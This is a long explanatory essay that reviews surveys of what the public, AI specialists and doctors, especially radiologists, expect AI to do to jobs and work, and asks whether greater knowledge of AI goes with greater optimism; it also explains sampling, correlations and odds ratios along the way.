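# What people expect AI to do to their work, and whether the optimists understand AI better

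## What these surveys measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing a letter, reading an X-ray or answering a customer's complaint. For more than a decade, pollsters, academics, governments and companies have asked the public what they expect from AI, and some researchers have asked members of a single profession similar questions. Many surveys also ask people how well they understand AI, and a smaller number test them. Together, the results bear on whether people who expect AI to be good for work know more about it, only feel that they do, or neither.

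Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, with 1,872 survey questions in total. They call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have not settled on common ways of measuring the same attitude. Two surveys can therefore seem to disagree when their questions were about different things.

### Jobs in the country, a profession, a job, a working day

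Optimism about AI and work means expecting AI's effect to be good on balance. Researchers ask about its effect on at least four things: jobs in the country, the respondent's profession, the respondent's own job, and the quality of the work.

A hypothetical 58-year-old nurse on a surgical ward could hold four different expectations about AI and work without contradicting herself. She expects fewer jobs in the country, because her nephew works in a call centre and has watched his team shrink. She expects nursing to hold steady, because patients still need someone to turn them, wash them and notice when they have gone quiet. She thinks her own job is safe, if only because she retires in six years. And she expects her work to get better, because the ward's new software drafts her notes and saves her most of an hour each shift. A pollster who asked only about national employment would count her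 as a pessimist, while a nursing society that asked only about paperwork would count her as an optimist.

These surveys measure people's views about AI and jobs separately from their views about what AI does for the work itself. In *Radiology Residents’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 3,666 doctors training to read medical scans, about 30% agreed that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists, while 73% agreed that it helps to improve diagnoses and reduce errors. Lin and Parker (2025), in *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, asked American workers about their own job opportunities and, separately, about what chatbots did for their work. Workers found chatbots more helpful for speed than for quality.

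Some survey questions measure whom people expect AI to affect, but not whether they expect the effect to be good. According to Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, 62% of American adults in one survey expected AI to have a "major impact" on workers over 20 years, and 28% expected a major impact on themselves. A major impact could be good or bad, so these figures don't measure optimism, even though they may seem to.

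Receptivity is willingness to use AI or to have it do a task, which is different from what someone expects AI to do to their work. For example, a translator can use machine translation every day and still expect it to end her career.

### How the form of a question shapes the answers

The Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The question does not mention work, so the answers are at best a rough guide to optimism about work. In June 2026, 37% chose "equally", and the survey does not show whether they would pick excitement or concern if they had to choose one.

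Reports of survey results can also leave out the middle answer. Dreksler and colleagues cite British data from the Office for National Statistics, in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought it had more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. The first two figures alone correctly show that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, but they omit the largest group. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) leaves the "equally" group out of a chart, though it discloses this in a note underneath.

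Another approach is to ask about hope and worry separately. In the Pew Research Center (2025) survey that Lin and Parker reported, 52% of workers said they were worried about future AI use in the workplace and 36% said they felt hopeful. Workers could be both, so these totals don't divide them into two separate groups. Without a count of those who gave both answers, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 36% of workers.

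A single survey question often groups ambivalent people, who are both hopeful and worried, with people who have no opinion. For example, "equally concerned and excited" fits both someone who feels the two strongly and someone who feels only a little of each. Pew's question about jobs in the country is better in one respect, because it offers "not sure" as well as "will not make much difference".

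Surveys of professions often use a shorter question, such as "Do you fear that AI will replace you?", with the options yes, maybe and no. A person might answer "maybe" because she puts the chance at one in two, because she expects to lose half of her tasks and keep the rest, or because she has never thought about it. The researcher has to decide how to treat the maybes, and that decision can change the result, as an example below shows.

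### Rating yourself and taking a test

Self-rated understanding is how well a person says they understand AI. Tested knowledge is a person's score on questions with right and wrong answers. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured both in schoolteachers in Taiwan.

In one self-rating item, teachers marked the statement "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A confident teacher could mark 5 without having to identify an AI device.

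One test question concerns "temperature", a chatbot setting that controls how far the program strays from its most predictable wording. The teachers had to choose which of four tasks based on a video game best suited a high temperature. The right answer is brainstorming new costume designs, because variety helps there. Variety does harm in the other three tasks, which called for accuracy or order: a guide to the game's maps, a list of the characters' abilities and a step-by-step strategy for winning.

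Researchers use the label "AI literacy" for both self-ratings and tests, which causes a good deal of confusion. A study of AI literacy may contain no questions that anyone could get wrong. Some self-rating items are not about understanding. Zhang and colleagues' scale includes "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology", which a worried person will agree with more readily than a relaxed one, regardless of what they know about AI.

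A test of knowledge can also rely partly on people's own ratings of their understanding. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) built a "science literacy" score from three questions in a worldwide survey. In one, the interviewer read out a definition of science and asked how much of it the person had understood. "A lot" counted as the correct answer. Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge that the three questions were not written to measure literacy.

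A proper test also has limits. Zhang and colleagues complain that some published tests use technical terms most teachers have never met, and so may measure knowledge of jargon instead of the ability to use AI in a classroom. Their own temperature question seems to have a mild form of the same problem.

Overestimation means rating one's knowledge or performance above what a test shows. A confidence rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a test score of 12 out of 25, so Zhang and colleagues converted both into distances from the group average. By their measure, a teacher overestimates herself if her self-rating is high and her test score is low compared with those of other teachers. This does not mean that she predicted her own score and got it wrong.

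### Who answered

In a probability sample, every member of a known population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, which lets researchers project the result to the whole population. Pew's survey of June 2026 had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. If Pew drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 1.8 points of the figure it would get by asking every adult in the country. The margin covers only random sampling error, so a small margin doesn't correct for a badly worded question.

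A convenience sample consists of people whom the researchers could reach and who chose to answer. Zhang and colleagues sent their survey through mailing lists to more than 2,000 teachers and trainee teachers, with a small gift card as thanks. Of these, 358 completed it, and the analysis used 288. Teachers with no interest in AI were presumably more likely to delete the email. Nobody knows how much that shifted the averages, and collecting more replies in the same way would not correct it.

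Most of what people know about attitudes to AI comes from samples of lower quality than Pew's. Of the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling details, only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% recruited online and tried to match the population, for instance by setting quotas for age and sex, and 43% recruited online and made no adjustment. For some groups a probability sample is hardly possible. Pew wanted to survey AI experts, but no list of them exists, so it surveyed people who had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024.

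A convenience sample can distort how two answers are related. Researchers who defend such samples by saying they want to know that relationship, not the average, are therefore only partly right. Suppose that, across a whole profession, knowledge of AI is unrelated to fear of it, but people who know little and feel calm tend to ignore the survey while everyone else replies. Among those who reply, the less knowledgeable are then mostly alarmed, so knowledge appears to go with calm.

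### How to read a correlation and an odds ratio

A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. At 0, knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. At 1, the two rise in fixed proportion, and at −1, one falls in fixed proportion as the other rises.

The values in between are easier to understand as counts of people. Of 100 people who scored in the upper half on a test of AI knowledge, you would expect 50 to be in the upper half for optimism too if there were no correlation. If both scores follow a bell curve, *r* = .05 raises that to about 52, a difference no one would notice in daily life. At *r* = .3 it is about 60, a real tendency with many exceptions. At *r* = .6 it is about 70, and you would probably notice the pattern among your colleagues.

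A statistically significant correlation can be small. In a simple random sample the size of Pew's, a correlation of .05 would pass the usual test of significance, because the test shows only whether chance alone could easily have produced it.

A correlation can also come from the way researchers measure understanding and optimism. Some people tend to choose high ratings whatever the question, so they give themselves a 5 for understanding AI and give AI a 5 for its prospects. This habit can make the two ratings correlate even if understanding and optimism are unrelated. The problem, called shared-method bias, is a greater risk when researchers ask people to rate their own understanding than when they test it. Neither method establishes cause and effect.

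An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of giving a particular answer. In a hypothetical survey, a researcher asks 200 nurses, 100 of whom have taken a course on AI, whether they fear that AI will replace them.

| | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Did not | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Whether the course is associated with less fear or more depends on how the researcher counts "maybe" answers. If only "yes" counts as fear, the odds of fear are 20 to 80 (0.25) with the course and 30 to 70 (0.43) without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.58. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the course is associated with less fear. If "maybe" also counts as fear, the odds become 60 to 40 with the course and 50 to 50 without it. The ratio is then 1.5, and the course is associated with more fear.

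Nurses who took the course were 1.2 times as likely to be afraid as those who didn't (60% compared with 50%), even though the odds ratio is 1.5. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages only when few people in either group give the answer. Researchers normally report a 95% confidence interval with an odds ratio, and if that interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

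### Why people expected knowledge to bring optimism

The idea that people who know more about a technology will be more hopeful about it is older than the surveys on AI. Researchers who study public understanding of science call it the deficit model, which holds that people distrust science because they know too little about it and would trust it more if they knew more. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the label to a draft paper criticizing the idea, which the sociologist Brian Wynne wrote for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988.

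Nerlich went back to *The Public Understanding of Science*, the report critics often blame for the model, and could not find the model there. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, endorsed the report in 1985. The report says that wider understanding of an issue "will not automatically lead to a consensus". The same chapter also complains that hostility or indifference to technology weakened British industry, so it is easy to see why readers thought the model was there.

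Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, sum up the expectation as "the more you know, the more you love it". They contrast this with a finding from the psychology of attitudes that knowledge makes an opinion firmer but not more favourable. If so, a well-informed critic is harder to win over than an uninformed one.

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) is the main attempt to settle the matter with data. It is a meta-analysis that reanalysed and pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys tested knowledge with true-or-false questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. After allowing for age, sex and education, Allum and colleagues found an average link of .08 between knowledge and favourable attitudes, on a scale that reads much like *r*. The link between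 general knowledge and attitudes to science in general was .14. Sturgis and colleagues later found a link of .16 with data from a much wider range of countries, and people who rated their own knowledge highly were also more favourable. They caution that the cause may run the other way, since people who like science have more reason to learn about it.

So the deficit model has some support, but not much. AI researchers seem to have adopted it anyway. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Communications of the ACM about a University College London survey in which AI researchers attributed the public's lack of trust to low AI literacy.

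For AI and work, the most useful finding in the meta-analysis is probably that the link between knowledge and attitudes changed when the questions became specific. General scientific knowledge had practically no link with attitudes to genetically modified food, and a slightly negative one with attitudes to what science can do for the environment. A positive link with attitudes to modified food reappeared when the quiz covered biology and genetics. AI in the workplace is also a specific application, which is a reason to test people on AI rather than on science in general. It differs from the other topics because respondents have to make a forecast. There is no known answer to how many jobs there will be in twenty years, as there is to whether lasers focus sound waves, so even very well-informed people have no agreed answer to converge on.

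## National surveys, and AI specialists asked the same questions

Americans have grown more worried about AI. In 2021, 37% of adults told the Pew Research Center that AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2026 the share was 52%, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The share who felt more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9% over the same period.

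Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when concern went from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022, though two polls aren't enough to prove it.

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 were the least worried age group in 2021, and now only people over 65 are more worried than they are. Figures for a single age group are less precise than national ones. In a larger Pew survey in 2024, the margin of error for under-30s was 4.1 points, but changes of 12 and 13 points are too big to be explained by sampling error.

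Pew's question about jobs in the country shows a more recent shift. The share of adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs. Under-30s again moved most, from 61% to 73%. The share among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 69% to 72%, while their general concern about AI dropped by nine points over the same period.

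Americans are less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* reports a February 2026 survey that asked about AI's effects in general, not its effects on work. For society, 40% expected a negative effect over 20 years and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

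In 2024, Pew found that 43% thought AI was more likely to harm them and 24% thought it was more likely to benefit them, with a third unsure. The fall from 43% to the 31% in 2026 doesn't show that people have become more optimistic, because the hopeful share is practically the same in both surveys. In 2026 people could also answer "equally positive and negative", and the 27% who did probably account for much of the drop in the share expecting harm.

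### The economy and one's own job

The same contrast appears when pollsters ask about work. From June 11 to 16, 2026, the market research company Ipsos surveyed a probability sample of 1,533 Americans who had a job or wanted one (*Groundwork Collaborative Survey*, 2026). Asked what AI in workplaces would do across the American economy, 67% said it would make the worker experience worse and 30% said it would improve it. Asked about their own jobs, 34% of employed people expected AI to improve the job, 24% expected it to make the job harder or less satisfying, 6% expected it to replace them, and 34% expected no effect.

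The pessimistic share falls from 67% to 30% when people are asked about their own jobs, while the hopeful share barely changes, from 30% to 34%. Some of the drop probably reflects the belief that trouble happens to other people. Some may also come from the answer options, since only the question about people's own jobs let doubtful respondents choose "no effect".

The economy question also combined several claims in each answer. The hopeful answer was that AI would free up time and help with challenging tasks, and the gloomy one was that it would eliminate jobs and put workers under more pressure. No answer fitted someone who expected AI to both save time and eliminate jobs.

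The Groundwork Collaborative, which Common Dreams describes as a progressive think tank, commissioned the poll. It campaigns on economic inequality, and its stake in the issue shows more in the publicity than in the data. According to the subtitle of its *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace*, majorities believe that AI will "direct benefits only to the top", but 16% said that only owners and executives would benefit. Another 35% said that "mostly" owners and executives would benefit, and only the two groups combined make a majority.

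Press coverage was even less precise. Common Dreams reported that just a third of workers expected AI to improve their jobs and that the rest rejected the idea that it would take over tedious tasks. The report combined two separate questions and left out the third of employed people who expected AI to have no effect on their jobs.

The results by education are more useful for judging whether understanding AI makes people more optimistic. In Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 46% of workers with a college degree expected AI to improve their own job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. But on the economy question, graduates were about as pessimistic as everyone else. If education made people hopeful by teaching them about AI, it would probably affect both answers. More likely, graduates have jobs in which AI is useful. Among white-collar workers, 54% used it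 at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

Estimates of how many workers fear losing their job to AI vary widely, mostly because pollsters ask about it in different ways. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees from February 4 to 19, 2026, 18% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). A later Gallup poll asked about worry instead of likelihood and got a higher figure (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, September 2026). *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Reuters, 2026) reports a still higher figure, from a poll that also counted fears for other members of the household.

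| What respondents said | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI will replace my job (one of five descriptions to choose from) | Ipsos, June 2026 | 6% |
| My job is very or somewhat likely to go within five years | Kemp, February 2026 | 18% |
| I worry that technology could make my job obsolete | Saad, September 2026 | 27% |
| I fear AI could put me or someone in my household out of work | Reuters, June 2026 | 53% |

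These numbers are compatible. The 6% are people who chose a flat prediction over four milder descriptions, while people in the 18% only had to think the loss somewhat likely. The 53% includes people who feel safe themselves but worry about a husband or an adult daughter.

Changes over time are easier to interpret, as long as the question stays the same. On Gallup's likelihood question, the share of workers who thought they were likely to lose their job rose from 15% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026) to 18% in February 2026. Half of workers in 2025 thought this "not at all likely" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Saad found that the share who were worried rose by seven points in a year. Both trends are in the same direction as the answers to Pew's question about jobs in the country.

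Fear is also higher among people who use AI often or work where it has been adopted. In Kemp's survey, 23% of employees whose organisation had adopted AI thought their job was likely to go, compared with 18% of all employees. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, also found more fear among frequent users. These findings count against the idea that familiarity reassures people. But employees in organisations with AI also more often reported both job cuts (23% against 16%) and hiring (34% against 28%), so they may be reacting to these changes rather than to anything they have learned about AI.

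In the same organisations, 65% said that AI had improved their productivity and efficiency. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that the share of employees whose organisation had adopted AI rose from 41% in the first quarter of 2026 to 47% in the second.

### Other countries

In Britain, too, more people thought AI's main impact on jobs was to replace workers (32%) than to assist them (24%), King's College London reported. For *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 adults in Germany to rate statements about AI's future, including statements about jobs. The average rating was about −20 on a scale from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive).

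Attitudes to AI seem to differ between richer and poorer countries. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey by Kelley and colleagues (2021) of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. People in developed countries mostly expressed worry and futuristic expectations, while people in developing countries expressed more excitement. The survey predates ChatGPT and covered AI in general, so it is limited evidence about work today. Still, if knowledge of AI explained the difference, people in Brazil, India and Nigeria would have to know more about it than people in Canada and France. Different economic prospects seem a more likely cause.

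### AI specialists and the public

People who research or build AI presumably understand it better than almost anyone else, so comparing their views with the public's seems like a quick way to find out whether understanding AI makes people more optimistic about it. Pew made the largest such comparison in 2024. It surveyed 5,410 adults in August, and between August and October it asked many of the same questions of 1,013 specialists who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* gives more detail on jobs.

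| Expectation for the next 20 years | Public | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will be good for the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| Fewer jobs in the country | 64% | 39% |
| More jobs in the country | 5% | 19% |
| Fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
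| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers | 43% | 31% |

Among the specialists, 73% were hopeful about how people will do their jobs, 50 percentage points more than among the public. They were less hopeful about the number of jobs, with 39% expecting fewer, twice the share that expected more. At least 12% must therefore have been hopeful about how people will work while also expecting fewer jobs.

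The specialists were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. They were almost twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, and 51% of them, compared with 19% of the public, said that AI could already drive people around better than professional drivers. Believing that AI works well can make people more pessimistic about the workers whose jobs it can do. For teachers, the public was more likely than the specialists to expect fewer jobs.

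Both surveys date from 2024. Comparing the specialists' 39% with the public's 71% from June 2026 could exaggerate the gap, because specialists may also have changed their minds since 2024.

The figures for specialists are also less solid than those for the public. Pew had email addresses for 7,933 people, but its first invitations drew so few replies that it rewrote them and began offering a $25 gift card. Pew Research Center (2025) reports a final response rate of 12%. Pew could not weight the answers to match the profession because it had no reliable figures on the profession's make-up. Of those who replied, 74% were men and 40% were students. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a large academic meeting on machine learning, to trade events such as the AI and Big Data Expo, so "specialist" covers both people who invent methods and people who sell products.

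A smaller survey, mostly of Europeans, found a similar gap, but both groups were much more pessimistic than in Pew's survey. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared the views of 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public surveyed in 2025. They found that 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected AI's future effect on society to be negative. In Pew's survey, the equivalent shares for AI's effect on the United States were 35% and 15%.

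Part of the difference must come from the questions, since Pew's respondents could choose "not sure". Part probably comes from recruitment, because Loakman and Lin used university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people answer each other's surveys. But the gap between the two groups is 26 points in one survey and 20 in the other. I would trust this gap more than the percentages themselves if Loakman and Lin had chosen their practitioners differently.

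They asked everyone to rate their own general and technical knowledge of AI from 1 to 5, but didn't test it. They then removed self-described practitioners who rated themselves below 3, which left 76 of the 102 who replied. This was sensible, since some people may call themselves practitioners by mistake. But if people who are confident in their knowledge are also more optimistic, removing the less confident ones makes practitioners as a group look more optimistic than they are.

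Brauner and colleagues' German study has the same weakness. They surveyed the 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic specialists, whom they recruited through their own contacts and published email addresses. The specialists had to claim at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year in the field, and eleven of the 119 claimed only "basic knowledge".

Each participant rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, for likelihood, risk, usefulness and overall value. One statement was that AI "creates many jobs", but most had nothing to do with work. Both groups' average ratings of overall value were negative, at −4 for specialists and −20 for the public. Whether someone was a specialist accounted for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers. The two groups largely agreed about which developments would be good and which bad, with a correlation of .86 between their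 average ratings of the 71 statements.

Brauner and colleagues found that specialists' average ratings were more spread out than the public's, and suggest that specialists have a more nuanced view. The small number of specialists could also explain the difference. With 119 specialists rating 15 statements each, a statement got about 25 ratings from specialists, against about 230 from the public. Averages of 25 ratings vary by chance roughly three times as widely as averages of 230.

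### Does knowledge explain the gap?

All three surveys found specialists more hopeful than the public. Their greater knowledge may explain this, but specialists also differ from the public in many other ways, and the surveys allow a rough check on some of them.

Sex is the easiest to check. Among Pew's specialists, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, including 63% of men and 36% of women. If half of the specialists had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%. Among the public it was 17%, so the surplus of men explains perhaps six points of the 39-point gap. Male and female specialists differ by 27 points even though both work in the field.

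Self-selection is harder to rule out. People who find AI thrilling have more reason to make a career of it than people who think it will do more harm than good, so specialists may have been hopeful before they entered the field. Sturgis and colleagues raised the same possibility about science in general. A single survey can't show whether the hope came before the expertise, because it reaches specialists only after they have chosen their careers.

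Money may also explain some of the specialists' optimism. In Pew's survey, 76% of specialists expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Specialists in private companies were somewhat more likely than those at universities to expect a positive effect on the country (63% to 55%). They differed much more about companies themselves, with 60% of university specialists having little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. Where specialists work therefore seems to affect their view of companies more than their view of AI. But academics also have a financial interest in AI, because they need grants and students, and many of those students hope for jobs in the industry.

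Self-interest might make people optimistic about AI even if they have no special knowledge of it. In the King's College London research, 56% of British employers said AI was mainly assisting workers and 12% said it was mainly replacing them, almost the reverse of the public's view. Employers may know more than the public about what happens in their own firms, but few are AI specialists, and they stand to gain if AI makes their staff more productive. Loakman and Lin raise a similar conflict of interest over copyright. In their survey, 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be free to train AI on protected work without consent.

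Only 11% of the AI specialists Pew surveyed expected AI to be good for elections, about the same as the public's 9%, and 70% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it. This counts against the idea that specialists were merely promoting their industry, since they should then have been optimistic about everything. The gap between specialists and the public was widest on work and the economy. That could mean that specialists know something about AI and work in particular, or equally that they expect to do well in those areas themselves.

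Job security probably matters too. In the Ipsos poll, 41% of unemployed people thought AI was having a negative impact on their line of work, compared with 27% of employed people. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports from Gallup data that employees who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already. Specialists might reasonably expect to find other work if their jobs disappeared, since 86% of those in Pew's survey had a postgraduate degree. But their current jobs are not obviously safe, as about half or more of them expected AI to reduce the number of software engineers. Makridis also found that workers worry more when generative AI can do a larger share of the tasks in their occupation. One specialist, however, told Pew's interviewers that they were excited about automated coding even though it competed with their own job.

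Brauner and colleagues' figures suggest that the public and specialists also differ in how much weight they give to risk. Members of the public who saw 10 points more risk in AI, but the same benefit, rated it 3.6 points lower overall, while specialists rated it only 2 points lower. Benefits affected ratings roughly equally in both groups. So even if a lesson on AI led a member of the public to accept a specialist's estimate of the risks, the two might still disagree about whether those risks were worth taking.

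The fairest comparison would be between AI specialists and people with similar education, pay and prospects who work on something else. Loakman and Lin come closest to this, because about 30% of their public respondents, some 60 people, worked in technology outside AI. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the public, though a sample this small could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result gives no sign that being technically minded makes people hopeful about AI, and it leaves open whether practitioners are optimistic because of what they know about AI or because their careers depend on it. Loakman and Lin nonetheless conclude, in line with the deficit model, that the public needs to become better informed.

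## Surveys of doctors, the most studied profession

Members of a single profession are much more alike than AI specialists and the public are, so if those who know more about AI are more hopeful, their knowledge is more likely to be the reason. Researchers have surveyed doctors more than any other profession. Many of these surveys cover radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, because software could find patterns in medical images well before chatbots could hold a conversation.

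### What radiologists feared in 2019

Between April and July 2019, a team led by Merel Huisman of University Medical Center Utrecht surveyed 1,041 radiologists and residents (doctors training in the specialty), most of them in Europe. The team asked whether AI put the diagnostic radiologist's job in danger, and 62% said no, 25% said maybe and 13% said yes. The team combined the "maybe" and "yes" answers and reported that 38% feared replacement.

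When those 401 people gave their reasons, 82% predicted that the radiologist's role would change but survive. Another 6% expected partial replacement and lower demand, and 10% suspected full replacement. That 10% was 42 people, or 4% of everyone who took part. The trade publication AuntMinnieEurope still ran the story under the headline *40% of radiologists fear being replaced by AI, survey says* (2021).

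Knowing what they knew about AI, 77% of respondents said they would choose radiology again, and 8% said they would not. AI has since increased demand for radiologists, according to an analyst quoted in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

### Knowledge that nobody tested

Huisman's team also asked respondents to rate their AI knowledge on a six-step scale. At the bottom, 4% had never heard of AI, while 30% chose "basic", 28% chose "intermediate", and 6%, at the top, were doing AI research or development. After adjusting for age, sex, type of hospital and other differences, the team found more fear among people with basic knowledge (odds ratio 1.56) and less among those with intermediate (0.40) or advanced knowledge (0.43). They concluded that limited knowledge is associated with fear, and that more training might therefore help hospitals adopt AI.

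The survey asked respondents to rate their own knowledge of AI and did not test it. The team headed a table "Self-assessed knowledge" and called the measure "entirely subjective" in their discussion of limitations, but their conclusion refers only to knowledge levels. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a later review, and *R-AI-diographers*, a later British survey of the staff who operate scanners, both cite the result as a finding about knowledge. It could just as well be a finding about confidence, since a radiologist who feels she understands new technology may also feel safe from it, however much she knows.

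The odds ratios may also not be comparable with one another. The published results don't identify the comparison groups, and the confidence intervals suggest there was more than one. Only 47 people had never heard of AI, too few to produce an interval as narrow as the one for basic knowledge (1.10 to 2.21), so the team must have used a larger comparison group there. The intervals for intermediate (0.20 to 0.80) and advanced knowledge (0.21 to 0.90) are about as wide as a comparison with the 47 would produce. If that is how the team calculated them, the three ratios don't belong on one scale, and the two reassuring ones show only that these radiologists were calmer than colleagues who had never heard of AI.

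Different comparison groups would also explain why the odds ratios for attitudes rise, fall and rise again as knowledge increases. The team counted respondents as having an "open and proactive attitude" if they thought radiologists should lead the development of AI, would use it themselves, would help data scientists build it and planned to learn about it. Overall, 48% met all four conditions. The odds ratio was 4.78 for people who had only heard of AI, 0.58 for those with basic knowledge, 11.65 for intermediate and 17.65 for advanced. Taken at face value, these results mean that radiologists become more favourable to AI when they hear of it, less favourable when they learn the basics and more favourable again when they learn more. The team suggests that people with a little knowledge haven't yet learned what AI can't do, but admits that its data can't show the reason.

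The two largest ratios are also very imprecise, with intervals of about 4 to 32 for intermediate knowledge and about 6 to 51 for advanced knowledge. Part of the link is also to be expected, because a third of the "advanced" group were already doing AI research or development and so were likely to say that they would work with data scientists.

The four questions measure how receptive radiologists are to AI, not how optimistic they are about jobs. The team found that those keenest to work with AI were about as likely as the others to fear replacement.

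The way respondents were recruited may also have skewed the results. The team emailed the members of three national societies, and 13.7% replied in the Netherlands, 2.6% in Italy and 2.2% in France. It recruited 30% of respondents through social media and personal contacts. The team accepts that radiologists who didn't respond probably know less about AI and fear it more, but argues that the associations it found should still hold. They may not, because radiologists who knew little about AI and weren't worried by it had the least reason to answer 39 questions.

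### Radiologists since ChatGPT

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2019 question comes from the European Society of Radiology, which asked its members in 2018 and again in early 2024 how AI would affect the number of radiologists' jobs over the next five to ten years. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share expecting more jobs fell from 32% to 20%. The share expecting fewer rose from 23% to 28%, and the share expecting no change rose from 44% to 52%. Radiologists had become less hopeful, but the share expecting no change grew more than the share expecting fewer jobs.

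In the 2018 survey, 23% of all respondents expected fewer jobs. Huisman's team cited the survey in support of their own result of 38%, but put its share at 42%, which is the figure among respondents who expected some change.

In 2024, 24% of respondents were neither radiologists nor radiology residents, compared with about 1% in 2018. Only 2% of the 28,000 members invited in 2024 completed the survey. Zanardo and colleagues suggest that the low response rate is a good sign, because frightened members would have used the survey to say so. Members may also have been too busy to respond.

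The surveys also suggest that experience with AI reduces fear. Among respondents who used AI in their clinical work, 25% expected fewer jobs, compared with 31% of non-users, but chance could explain the difference. In *Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices Related to Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a survey of Indian radiologists and residents, 28% rated their concern that AI would take over radiologists' jobs within ten years at 4 or 5 out of 5. Respondents over 50 were more concerned than younger ones, whereas in 2019 Huisman's team had found that fear fell with age.

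### How many doctors expect to lose work

Surveys that include other specialties give even more varied answers. *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence* (Cofini, Muselli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 587 Italian doctors recruited through social media, conferences and word of mouth. *Physician perceptions of artificial intelligence in Northern Italy healthcare* (Torricelli, Torricelli and colleagues, 2025) emailed 362 hospital doctors and got 176 replies, about half of them from radiologists. *Awareness and perceptions of artificial intelligence among pulmonologists and thoracic surgeons* (Özçıbık Işık, Özçelik and Kara, 2026) surveyed 302 lung specialists and chest surgeons in Turkey. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed radiologists who specialise in breast scans.

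| What respondents said | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat to the role of physicians | Cofini and colleagues | 12% |
| AI might threaten job security | Nenow and colleagues | 28% |
| AI will reduce the number of radiologists' jobs | Zanardo and colleagues | 28% |
| AI will reduce the need for physicians | Özçıbık Işık and colleagues | 68% |
| AI will reduce doctors' chances of employment | Torricelli and colleagues | 71% |

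The lowest and highest figures both come from Italy, and differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Cofini and colleagues asked doctors whether they agreed with a blunt statement; 56% disagreed and 32% were neutral. Torricelli and colleagues asked for the three main consequences of AI for medical employment, so a doctor with no strong view about jobs could easily choose "fewer chances of employment" as one of them. In the same survey, 65% said no specialty was at risk of extinction.

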